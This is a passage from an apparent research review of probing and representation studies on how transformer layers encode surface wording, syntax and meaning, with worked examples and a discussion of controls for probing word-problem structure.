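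Entropy fell towards the middle of the decoders and then rose. Meaning scores dipped at about 40% to 60% of the depth, where entropy was lowest and began to rise. This counts against the view that the most compressed layers hold the best representations. But compression can't be the whole cause of the dip, because a similar one appeared in KaLM, where every token can attend to the entire text and entropy stayed roughly constant.

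### Syntax and meaning separated by averaging

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) found that meaning is strong in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion weights. Some other studies have found it weak in the middle layers of the models they tested.

They used about 2,000 sentences of six to ten words. Each had a syntax twin, a sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "We must carefully observe the rules" was "We can barely see the stars". Each sentence also had an English paraphrase with a different structure, and translations into six languages.

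Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence should cancel out their various meanings and leave what they share, their syntax. In the same way, averaging a sentence's six translations should leave its meaning. To remove the syntax from a sentence vector X, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted its projection on the syntactic average S:

X' = X - [(X · S)/|S|²] S.

If X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), then X · S is 6, |S|² is 4, and X' is (3, 4) - 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). Nothing is left in the direction of S. They removed meaning with the same formula, using the average of the translations in place of S.

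To compute their similarity score, they found the nearest other original to each original sentence, then ranked how close the two corresponding twins (or paraphrases) were to each other. They repeated this in the opposite direction. The score is 1 minus twice the average rank divided by the number of sentences, so it is close to 1 if nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, which is a fairly loose match.

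When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. When they averaged those vectors, which discards word order, the twins still scored above 0.4. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their scores dropped clearly only at the last layer. In this model, syntax can therefore be distinguished from meaning mainly in the early layers, where syntax is already prominent but shared meaning is not. The central layers contain both.

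Removing the averages showed that the meaning and syntactic components are partly independent. Removing the meaning component made paraphrases much less similar, especially in the central layers, but hardly affected syntax twins. Removing the syntactic component also made paraphrases less similar, mostly in the central layers. However, it raised the best layer's success rate from 85% to 90% when the task was to find a sentence's paraphrase among its three nearest candidates. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length in the central layers.

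Rizwan and colleagues found a dip where Acevedo and colleagues found a peak, perhaps partly because Acevedo and colleagues used no distractors. Their paraphrases changed some of the words but kept the topic. If two sentences about rules are neighbours among the originals, their paraphrases are also about rules and are likely to be neighbours too. Topic alone could therefore produce a high score, whereas the captions with "inside" and "outside" require finer distinctions.

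The results also varied by model. Qwen2-7b resembled DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma3-12b the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier in the network and then fell to its lowest point.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) also found an early peak in the Gemma family. Karne used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of 16,384, and measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no words or script, yet their overlap in Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The paraphrase overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. If each text had 15 active features, an overlap of 0.57 would mean they shared about 11, and an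 overlap of 0.13 would mean they shared 3 or 4.

Pairs of English sentences with the same meaning but different wording had an average overlap of 0.63, which changed little across layers. If each layer removed more of the effects of wording, this overlap should have risen towards 1. Karne used only the last token's hidden state, which may hold less information about the sentence than an average over all tokens would.

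### One word in several uses

Single words allow tighter control than sentences because one word can have two meanings and two words can share a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, compared 407 words such as "bank" in sentences where human annotators had labelled the word senses. They measured neuron activations inside the small network in each layer, so their results apply to the layer's internal processing, not the hidden state it produces.

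Their measure, the lexical contribution ratio, combines four average similarities:

R_lex = [sim(same word, different sense) - sim(different word, same sense)] / [sim(same word, same sense) - sim(different word, different sense)].

Suppose the similarities are 0.50 for "bank" in its two senses, 0.25 for two synonyms, 0.60 for "bank" twice in one sense and 0.10 for unrelated words. R_lex is (0.50 - 0.25)/(0.60 - 0.10) = 0.5. A positive value means sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The two effects are equal at 0, and meaning has the larger effect below 0.

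The table shows R_lex for three small models. ELECTRA is an encoder trained to detect which tokens in a text are replacements. Ait Hou and Hwa number the 12 layers from 0 to 11, so their layer 0 is the first processing layer, called layer 1 here.

| Layer | Their number | BERT | ELECTRA | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | none | .778 | .727 | .713 |
| 1 | 0 | .662 | .686 | .735 |
| 4 | 3 | .471 | .428 | .494 |
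| 7 | 6 | .367 | .250 | .423 |
| 10 | 9 | .225 | .309 | .462 |
| 11 | 10 | .360 | .381 | .399 |
| 12 | 11 | .209 | .542 | .290 |

BERT's ratio falls by about two thirds from the first layer to the tenth, rises sharply at the eleventh, then falls to its lowest value, .209, in the last layer. (The table contradicts the paper's caption, which places the minimum at the layer with .225.) ELECTRA's ratio more than doubles between layers 7 and 12, possibly because its training task requires the top layer to judge whether a particular word belongs in its place.

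Across nine models with up to 70 billion weights, the ratio stayed above zero at every layer, meaning that a shared word made representations more similar than a shared meaning did. The gap shrank in deeper layers, but we can't tell from the ratio whether this happened because the senses of "bank" moved apart or because synonyms moved closer together.

The advantage of wording also depended on very few directions. In GPT-2, where each layer has 3,072 of these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa removed the 20 directions that best separated words from their synonyms. This lowered R_lex, averaged over layers, from .65 to .41, and removing 50 lowered it below zero. The toy example with cards and mowing had the same kind of imbalance.

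Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked the senses of ambiguous words through the layers of three decoders, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The hidden states of one word in two contexts differed most in the middle layers and became somewhat more alike in the upper layers, where the next-token predictions computed from them diverged most. Similar vectors in the upper layers therefore don't necessarily mean that the model has lost the distinction between senses.

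Two features of the design weaken this result. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose final predictions differed by a set amount, which favours a large divergence at the end. Also, in one of their examples, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so a decoder's hidden state for "bank" can't contain anything about the river. Some of the measured differences must therefore reflect the preceding words rather than the word's sense.

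### How much of a word's vector stays tied to the word

Even if the senses of a word separate with depth, its vector could still consist mostly of information about that particular word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this by splitting vectors into parts. They took words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and averaged each word's hidden states within each class. They then wrote each average as

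M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what all uses of word i share, and β(c) is what all words in class c share. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever remains, such as something specific to "walk" as a verb.

Suppose that a vector had only one number, with these invented averages:

| | Noun | Verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
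| **Mean** | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The item part for "walk" is 8 - 5 = 3, and the class part for verbs is 6 - 5 = 1. Together with the overall mean, they predict 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 10, so the interaction is 1. Squaring each part and summing over the four cells gives 36 for item, 4 for class and 4 for interaction, or 82%, 9% and 9% of the total.

Houghton and colleagues did this at every layer of six decoders with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared nouns with verbs for 78 words and subjects with objects for 49. To keep chance variation from inflating the parts, they estimated each part from two separate halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common.

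The interaction made up only 0.1% to 0.9% of the total at layer 0, as expected before any context has entered the vectors. It grew with depth and reached 10% to 24% for nouns and verbs and 5% to 9% for subjects and objects. The class part also grew, but the item part remained by far the largest, at 66% to 85% in the first comparison and 83% to 90% in the second. These percentages exclude variation between individual contexts, which made up 56% to 72% of the variation in the final layer.

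Noise and leftover context do not fully explain the interaction. With the item part and the shared class direction removed, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the two largest models, where chance is 50%. The preceding context alone could account for only 8% to 21% of the interaction in the final layer. However, some of the interaction may come from the way networks compute. When Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages that had no interaction, the networks often developed a slight one.

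In these models, grammatical information is encoded in a more word-specific form in deeper layers. Near the top layer, a vector for "walk" still mostly represents the word itself, but it also includes information about how the word is used, some of it in a form specific to "walk".

### Sentence meaning is still not problem structure

The evidence suggests that wording usually loses influence relative to meaning in deeper layers, but there is no particular layer at which meaning replaces it. The decline is also uneven, and in the decoders that Rizwan and colleagues tested, wording became harder to decode in the middle layers without any matching gain in meaning. The layer where meaning appears to peak varies with the model, the pooling method and how fine the distinctions in the test are.

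None of these studies tests problem structure. A paraphrase preserves both the story and the relations, so a layer can represent paraphrases similarly because of the story alone. For example, its representation of "A hippopotamus eats 4 of Larry's 9 cards" should be close to that of the original version of the problem, but this wouldn't show that the layer represents subtraction.

The two kinds of test can require opposite results. The problem about Frank's spending has the same equation as the hippopotamus problem but a completely different meaning. Conversely, "Larry has 9 cards left after a hippopotamus ate 4. How many were there at first?" keeps the characters, objects and numbers of the hippopotamus problem but requires addition.

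SugarCrepe++ comes closest to this last case when it changes only the relation between two objects, and even models trained to compare meanings struggled on those examples. But a model can distinguish "inside" from "outside" without representing how two quantities combine. Another way to look for abstraction is to measure intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies, but this doesn't identify what the vectors represent. A direct test needs labels for the structure itself, such as the operation or the equation.

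## Classifiers trained on each layer of BERT, and the dispute over their ordering

Most of the evidence that language models process text in stages comes from probes of BERT. In 2019, Jawahar et al. and Tenney et al. both reported that its layers encode properties of language in order from simpler to more abstract, and researchers still plan experiments around this result. For example, *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) places surface features in layers 1 to 5 and abstract semantic features in layers 10 to 12, then studies layer 8 because the transition should happen there. The published numbers support placing surface features before grammar much better than they support placing grammar before meaning.

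### Training and scoring a layer-wise probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know from which layers tense is decodable. The researcher collects sentences with a label for past or present, runs each one through a frozen BERT, and saves one vector per sentence from layer k. One of the simplest probes, logistic regression, then computes

P(past) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), where z = w1h1 + w2h2 + ... + w768h768 + b.

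Here h1 to h768 are the numbers in the saved vector. Training adjusts only the weights w1 to w768 and the constant b. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences, then trains a new probe for the next layer.

The accuracies mean little without a baseline. Guessing between two equally common labels gives 50% accuracy, but even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so some researchers also train the probe on an untrained copy of the model. A powerful probe can learn the task by itself, so *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), which looks for an Italian construction in four models of the BERT family, uses logistic regression at every layer. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, measure how much a probe can memorise.

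### Ten properties of a sentence in the CLS vector

Jawahar and colleagues probed the CLS vector of BERT-base for ten properties, grouped as surface, syntactic or semantic. They also probed an untrained BERT. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column gives the untrained model's accuracy at the layer where the trained model did best.

| Group | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Best | Untrained |
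|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 94.2 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 92.3 |
| Surface | Which word from a list the sentence contains | 24.9 | 69.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 0.2 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the grammatical tree | 35.9 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 28.3 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of main phrases | 63.6 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 44.6 |
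| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 50.3 | 74.4 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 49.9 |
| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 62.0 |
| Semantic | Singular or plural subject | 77.6 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 84.0 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 66.2 |
| Semantic | Singular or plural object | 76.7 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 61.1 |
| Semantic | Whether a random noun or verb replaces the original | 49.9 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 49.9 |
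| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | 53.9 | 58.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 49.8 |

Classifiers predict both surface properties less accurately in the upper layers. Accuracy for sentence length falls from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, and accuracy for word content falls from 69.8% at layer 4 to 42.8% at layer 11. But accuracy for word content is only 24.9% at layer 1, about half that of the last layer. It starts low because the classifiers use the CLS vector, which contains nothing about the sentence at layer 0.

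The semantic properties are less clearly concentrated in the top layers. Accuracy for tense stays within half a point from layer 5 to layer 12. Accuracy for swapped clauses is highest at layer 9 and then drops by almost four points. Only the replaced-word task has its highest accuracy at layer 12, and that is just 65.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The untrained model scored about 91% on sentence length even at layer 12, more than 20 points above the trained model, so depth alone doesn't remove this information. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information at the expense of such simple features. For word content, the untrained model scored below 1% at every layer, so pretraining accounts for nearly everything the probe found. Tense is in between, with 62% in the untrained model and 90% in the trained one at layer 9.

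Subtracting the untrained model's score can also change which layer ranks highest. On the task of telling whether the object is singular or plural, the trained model is most accurate at layer 7, but its lead over the untrained model is largest at layer 1 (26.3 points, compared with 21.1 at layer 7). This is because the untrained model was at chance at layer 1 but reached 63.5% at layer 2. A reader could therefore place this property near the bottom of BERT or in the middle, depending on whether they subtract the untrained score.

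In a separate test, Jawahar and colleagues masked a verb and used a probe to predict from its hidden state whether it should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. With no such distracting noun, accuracy rose from 90.9% at layer 1 to a peak of 95.7% at layer 8. With four, it rose from 20% at layer 1 to a peak of 48.9% at layer 9. A score far below 50% suggests the probe was relying on the nearer nouns. The grammatical rule is the same in all these sentences, but the average distance between subject and verb rises from 1.5 words with no distracting nouns to 13.3 with four, and the middle layers improve accuracy much more when that distance is long.

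Jawahar and colleagues also tried to rebuild BERT's vectors from its input embeddings and a label for each word's role in the sentence. At most layers, the error was smallest when the label gave the word's position in the grammatical tree. At layer 12, for instance, the error was 0.0278 with real trees and 0.0340 with random ones. Grammatical structure therefore still shapes the vectors at the top of BERT, which doesn't fit well with the view that only the middle layers encode syntax.

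### Probes with access to several layers

Tenney and colleagues argued that probing one layer at a time can miss information, since a model may spread it over several layers and discard some of it in higher layers. Their probes could draw on many layers at once. They worked mainly with BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and used eight tasks in which the probe labels a word or phrase, or a pair of them.

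The tasks were to identify parts of speech, phrase types, dependencies (grammatical links between words), types of named entity, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), properties of participants (such as whether they acted deliberately), and semantic relations between two expressions. Each probe received only the hidden states of the tokens it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

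The first measure uses mixing weights. For token i, the probe receives the weighted sum

v(i) = γ × [s(0)h(i, 0) + s(1)h(i, 1) + ... + s(L)h(i, L)],

where h(i, k) is the token's hidden state after layer k, L is the number of layers and γ is a scaling factor. The weights s(0) to s(L) are positive and add up to 1, and training sets them together with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity summarises them in one number:

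centre of gravity = 0 × s(0) + 1 × s(1) + ... + L × s(L).

The second measure is cumulative scoring. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on. The gain at layer k is the improvement from adding that layer:

gain(k) = score(k) - score(k - 1).

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by the gains:

expected layer = [1 × gain(1) + 2 × gain(2) + ... + L × gain(L)] / [gain(1) + gain(2) + ... + gain(L)].

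Here is an invented case with three layers.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with all layers up to this one | 60 | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Gain | | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3)/25 = 33/25 = 1.32. This calculation excludes the 60 points at layer 0 because they need no context. The centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.2. For the same task in the same model, the expected layer is closest to layer 1 and the centre of gravity is closest to layer 2.

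For many tasks in BERT-large, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain the early gains by saying that a probe can classify many easy cases correctly from shallow statistics, and only the difficult ones need the higher layers.

On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrase type, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This is roughly the order in which older language software ran separate programs for these tasks, which the paper's title calls the "classical NLP pipeline". The order was broadly the same in BERT-base, at about the same relative depth. But the information for the more semantic tasks was spread across the layers. For semantic relations and properties of participants, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the gains continued through nearly all layers.

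Individual sentences often departed from the order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city, then changed the label to an organisation (the team) after identifying it as the thing being smoked. They therefore identified a semantic role before settling on the entity type. Tenney and colleagues also caution that a probe can miss information that is present.

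### Testing the order statistically

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested both sets of published results. For the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, they compared each task's best layer with its place in the claimed order (1 for surface, 2 for syntactic, 3 for semantic). Their measure was Kendall's τ, which looks at the tasks two at a time:

τ = (C - D)/√(N1 × N2).

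C is the number of task pairs in which the supposedly later task has the higher best layer, and D is the number in which it has the lower one. N1 is the number of pairs whose tasks come from different groups, and N2 is the number whose tasks have different best layers. A τ of 1 means complete agreement with the claimed order, and 0 means no relation.

For all ten tasks, C is 24, D is 3, N1 is 31 and N2 is 40, so τ is 21/√1240 = 0.596. However, 16 of the 24 correctly ordered pairs consist of a surface task and one of the other eight tasks. Without the two surface tasks, C is 8, D is 3, N1 is 15 and N2 is 23, so τ drops to 5/√345 = 0.269. With only eight tasks, a value this large could easily arise by chance.

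Only the surface tasks stand apart from the others, because their accuracies vary much more across layers. Between layers 6 and 12, scores for sentence length and word content vary by about 20 points. Scores for each of the other eight tasks vary by less than 8 points, and those for tense by only half a point. When scores vary so little, small accidents of training can decide which layer scores highest. Niu and colleagues also assigned every task to a different layer, choosing the combination with the highest product of accuracies. Tense moved from layer 9 to layer 5, which lowered its accuracy by half a point, and τ for the eight syntactic and semantic tasks fell to 0.049.

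The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number arguably belong to grammar. If the three tense and number tasks join the syntactic group, 10 of the 12 comparisons between the groups follow the claimed order, the other two are ties, and τ rises to about 0.60. But the semantic group then contains only the replaced-word and swapped-clause tasks, which provide very little evidence for a separate layer of meaning.

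In Tenney and colleagues' results, one summary measure, the expected layer, correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), while the other, the centre of gravity, correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues distrust the strong correlation because a task's expected layer also depends on how widely its gains are spread. A task that gained equally at each of 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though no layer mattered more than another. A task that gained mostly at layer 1 would have a much lower value. Tasks later in the pipeline had more evenly spread gains, and the order correlated at r = -0.869 with a measure of how uneven the gains were. All eight tasks had their largest gain within the first four layers, six of them at layer 1. Semantic tasks thus seem to start improving about as early as grammatical ones and to continue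 for longer.

The weak correlation is questionable too. It includes all eight tasks, even the two that Tenney and colleagues had described as having nearly uniform mixing weights. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 put the centre of gravity at 12 regardless of where the task belongs in the pipeline, which weakens any correlation. With eight data points, a p-value of 0.44 is also consistent with either a modest relation or none.

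Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each token and each layer for every sentence. They trained it on the ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the results after each of 30 passes through the data, for 600 results per task. Again τ was moderate for all ten tasks (0.503) and low without the surface tasks (0.134).

The layer GridLoc relied on varied a lot from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. The standard deviation also changed with the random seed, and for swapped words it was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. The tokens GridLoc relied on were much more stable. It gave most weight to the verb or its ending for tense (usually at every layer), the word in question for word content, and the CLS token for sentence length. It may therefore be better to ask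 where in the sentence a property is located than which layer it is in. Tree depth was the exception, because the tokens differed by layer, with the probe relying on prepositions in lower layers (3.2 on average) and nouns in higher ones (7.3).

### Distance and labelling schemes

The agreement test with "keys" and "cabinet" suggested that long distances require more layers. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) examined whether distance could explain the pipeline order. It defined an example's context length as the distance from the first to the last token that the label concerns. This is the length of the name for a named entity, and the distance between the two words for a dependency. In BERT-base, the expected layers for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and semantic relations all rose as the researchers included longer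 examples.

Differences in length can even reverse the order of two tasks. The numbers below are invented, and the overall values assume that short and long examples have the same total gain.

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.7 |
| Named entities | 3 | 6 | 10% | 3.3 |

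Dependencies come before entities among both short and long examples, but they appear to come later overall because most of them are long. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same reversal in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities within every range of lengths, but a higher one when all the dependencies covered at least nine tokens and all the entities covered three to five.

To remove the effect, one can give both tasks the same mix of lengths and average the differences:

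adjusted difference = the sum over lengths c of P(c) × [E2(c) - E1(c)],

where P(c) is the share of examples with length c, and E1(c) and E2(c) are the two tasks' expected layers at that length. In the invented example it is one layer, whatever the mix. For one real pair of tasks, this adjustment changed the difference by 1.24 layers. For another it removed 86% of the difference.

Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by choosing the lengths freely for each task. That is about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the order is not completely arbitrary, but a published ranking partly reflects the examples in the dataset. This matters for word problems, where the quantities are often in different sentences. A probe for the equation could peak at a higher layer than a probe for individual words simply because it depends on information from further away.

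The labelling scheme can also change which layers appear to encode a property. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles using three schemes on the same sentences. In "Larry buys cards", PropBank labels Larry with the general code Arg0, VerbNet labels him an Agent, and FrameNet labels him a Buyer. The English data had 5 role labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet.

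They learned separate mixing weights for the verb and for the participant. For the participant, the probe used roughly the same layers under all three schemes as it did for dependencies. For the verb, it again used the layers associated with syntax under PropBank, but under VerbNet and FrameNet it used lower layers associated with words and their dictionary forms. Those two schemes group verbs by meaning or behaviour, so the probe has to recognise the verb. FrameNet is the most detailed semantic scheme of the three and PropBank is the closest to syntax, so the lower layers for FrameNet verbs are the opposite of what "semantics at the top" would predict.

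PropBank labels were consistent within groups of related verbs in the German data but not in the English data, and the German verb weights resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. A difference in how annotators had used the same set of labels was enough to change the layer profile.

### Where information first becomes available

A layer can have the highest accuracy without having added much. In the three-layer example above, layer 3 has the best score, but layer 1 supplies 20 of the 25 points gained. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured the gain over the previous layer:

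local gain(k) = accuracy from layers k - 1 and k together - accuracy from layer k - 1.

Because both terms include the previous layer, information lost at layer k doesn't hide what that layer adds. They then expressed each gain as a share of the model's total positive gains.

They chose two pairs of tasks in which one task should clearly need more context than the other. In the first pair, the probe had to identify the part of speech of words used in their usual role or in an unusual one, such as "cards" as a verb in "the bouncer cards the hippopotamus". In the second pair, it had to find a word's parent in the grammatical tree (the word it depends on) or the parent of that parent. The table shows averages over seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained for a different language.

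| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest local gain | Share of gains from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The harder task in each pair reaches its highest accuracy at a later layer. But the largest local gains come in the first few layers for all four tasks, and even earlier for unusual parts of speech than for usual ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help these probes most are surprisingly shallow. The expected order still partly holds, since the grandparent task depends somewhat more on later layers than the parent task does.

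The results also varied between the seven models. Accuracy for unusual parts of speech was highest at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. Layer 1 supplied 44% of the gains for usual parts of speech in Finnish and none in German or Turkish. No grouping of the lower layers gave the same task order in all seven models, so one model's profile can't be taken as a general rule. The cause of the variation is unclear because the models differ in training data and other details as well as language.

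In a later test of BERT, *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found an even more abrupt rise in accuracy. Its linear probes, trained to distinguish four types of sentence construction, scored near the chance level of 25% at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 through layer 12. In contrast, *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) reports that probes for a noun-to-noun construction, the pattern in "day to day", did best in the late-middle layers. So even grammatical constructions, a fairly narrow category, are not tied to a single layer.

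### Evidence from more models

RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained differently, and its results differ somewhat from BERT's. In *MoLEx* (2025), its last layer did well on almost all of the tasks, while word content was much harder to decode than in BERT. The paper still describes the same progression from superficial to syntactic to semantic information. For the newer encoder ModernBERT, *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) predicted parts of speech from geometric measurements instead of hidden states, with 39% accuracy compared with 18% for a shuffled control. This links parts of speech to the geometry of the model's layers but doesn't locate grammar in any particular layer.

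The version of Li and Subramani's paper subtitled *Finding Lexical Identity and Inflectional Features in Modern Language Models* covers many more models, 25 in all with up to 8 billion weights, and six languages. Their probes used the hidden state of the word itself, so the results weren't affected by how little the CLS vector encodes in the early layers. As the previous section described, a word's dictionary form was easiest to decode in the early layers, while its inflection stayed decodable throughout. The decline for dictionary forms was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, while scores for Chinese and Russian stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in later layers.

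The probes for dictionary forms scored barely higher than probes trained on arbitrary labels for each word. This suggests that their high scores in the early layers came from recognising individual word forms, which is information about wording. Those scores aren't good evidence that the early layers group "walk" with "walked" because of their shared meaning. For inflection, probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on arbitrary ones by 0.4 to 0.6, so they had found something more general than individual word forms.

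Li and Subramani also probed two 7-billion-parameter decoders at various points during pretraining. Inflection was highly decodable from the earliest point they tested. Accuracy for dictionary forms was highest early on and tended to decline with further training. Sentence length, another surface property, was likewise easier to decode from the untrained BERT than from the trained one. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the contrast between inflection and dictionary forms may have a simpler explanation, which is that dictionary forms are harder to classify because there are far more of them than inflections.

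For syntax, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles. Of these, 56 used probes and reported where syntactic information was strongest, most often in the middle layers. The studies usually described syntax as weaker in the other layers, not absent, and they drew the line between "middle" and "upper" in different places. They also shouldn't be counted as 56 independent confirmations, since BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review as a whole, and BERT with its variants for 58%. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the best layer for a syntax probe was in the first half of most of the models it tested, and that success in probing did not explain how well the models did on targeted tests of syntax.

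Very few studies give a margin of error for a layer. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, do so for eight decoders from the Llama and Qwen families. They looked for two boundaries dividing each model into lower, middle and upper segments by combining changes in probe accuracy, in the geometry of the hidden states and in attention. They then repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original data, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval for each boundary.

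| Model | Layers | Lower boundary | Width of interval | Upper boundary | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 19 | 24 | 17 |

In six of the eight models, at least one interval was more than 20 layers wide. Llama-2-7B has only 32 layers, so its two 22-layer intervals must overlap, and the data don't separate its two boundaries. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions in the models. If they are right, a single boundary layer describes such a model poorly. Only Qwen1.5-14B had two narrow intervals, and its boundaries were at layers 2 and 9 of 40, far below those of the Llama models. None of these models is an encoder, so the widths don't carry over to BERT, but they show that a precise-looking layer number can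 be very uncertain.

### Grammar and the relations in a word problem

In BERT, the probes give reasonable support for the usual summary's account of the lower layers, at least for wording. A sentence's length and the words it contains become harder to decode in the upper layers, though much of this information survives to the top. Grammatical properties become decodable early, often within the first few layers, and most remain so. The probes give much weaker support for a later stage devoted to meaning.

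None of the tasks tests problem structure. In the SVAMP problem where Jack gives Mary some of his pens, changing one name in the question turns a subtraction into an addition. Of the ten properties that Jawahar and colleagues tested, this change could affect only word content. The sentence's length, syntax tree, tense and the grammatical number of its subject stay the same.

Two of the tasks that Tenney and colleagues used come closer to problem structure. Semantic roles identify Jack as the giver and Mary as the recipient, and coreference links the name in the question to one of them. A solver needs both facts to choose between adding and subtracting. But even if a classifier can decode both facts from a layer, that layer may still contain nothing about the choice, which also depends on combining them with the quantities in the other sentences.

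## Classifiers for problem structure, and the controls they need

Researchers can look for problem structure directly by training a probe to predict a problem's operation or the links between its quantities. But the cue words that helped Patel and colleagues' solvers can also help a probe, which can score well just by recognising verbs such as "eats" and "spends" that usually go with subtraction.

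### Verbs that give away the operation

Suppose a researcher has 200 problems, 50 for each of four verbs. Most ask for a quantity at the end of the story ("How many cards are left?"). A few ask for the quantity at the start ("How many were there at first?"), which reverses the operation.

| Verb | Asks about the end | Asks about the start |
|---|---|---|
| eats | 45 subtractions | 5 additions |
| spends | 45 subtractions | 5 additions |
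| finds | 45 additions | 5 subtractions |
| earns | 45 additions | 5 subtractions |

If the researcher splits the problems at random into training and test sets, a probe that learns only which operation usually goes with each verb will score about 90%. It can do this at any layer where the verb is decodable, including layer 0.

A stricter split holds out whole verbs, so that the researcher trains the probe on "eats" and "finds" and tests it on "spends" and "earns". A probe that had only memorised the training verbs would score 50%, the same as guessing. But "eats" and "spends" both describe a loss, and if their vectors reflect this, the probe could score 90% again by detecting losses. It would still be relying on word meaning rather than problem structure. Holding out whole stories has the same limitation, because a new story can contain the same cue words.

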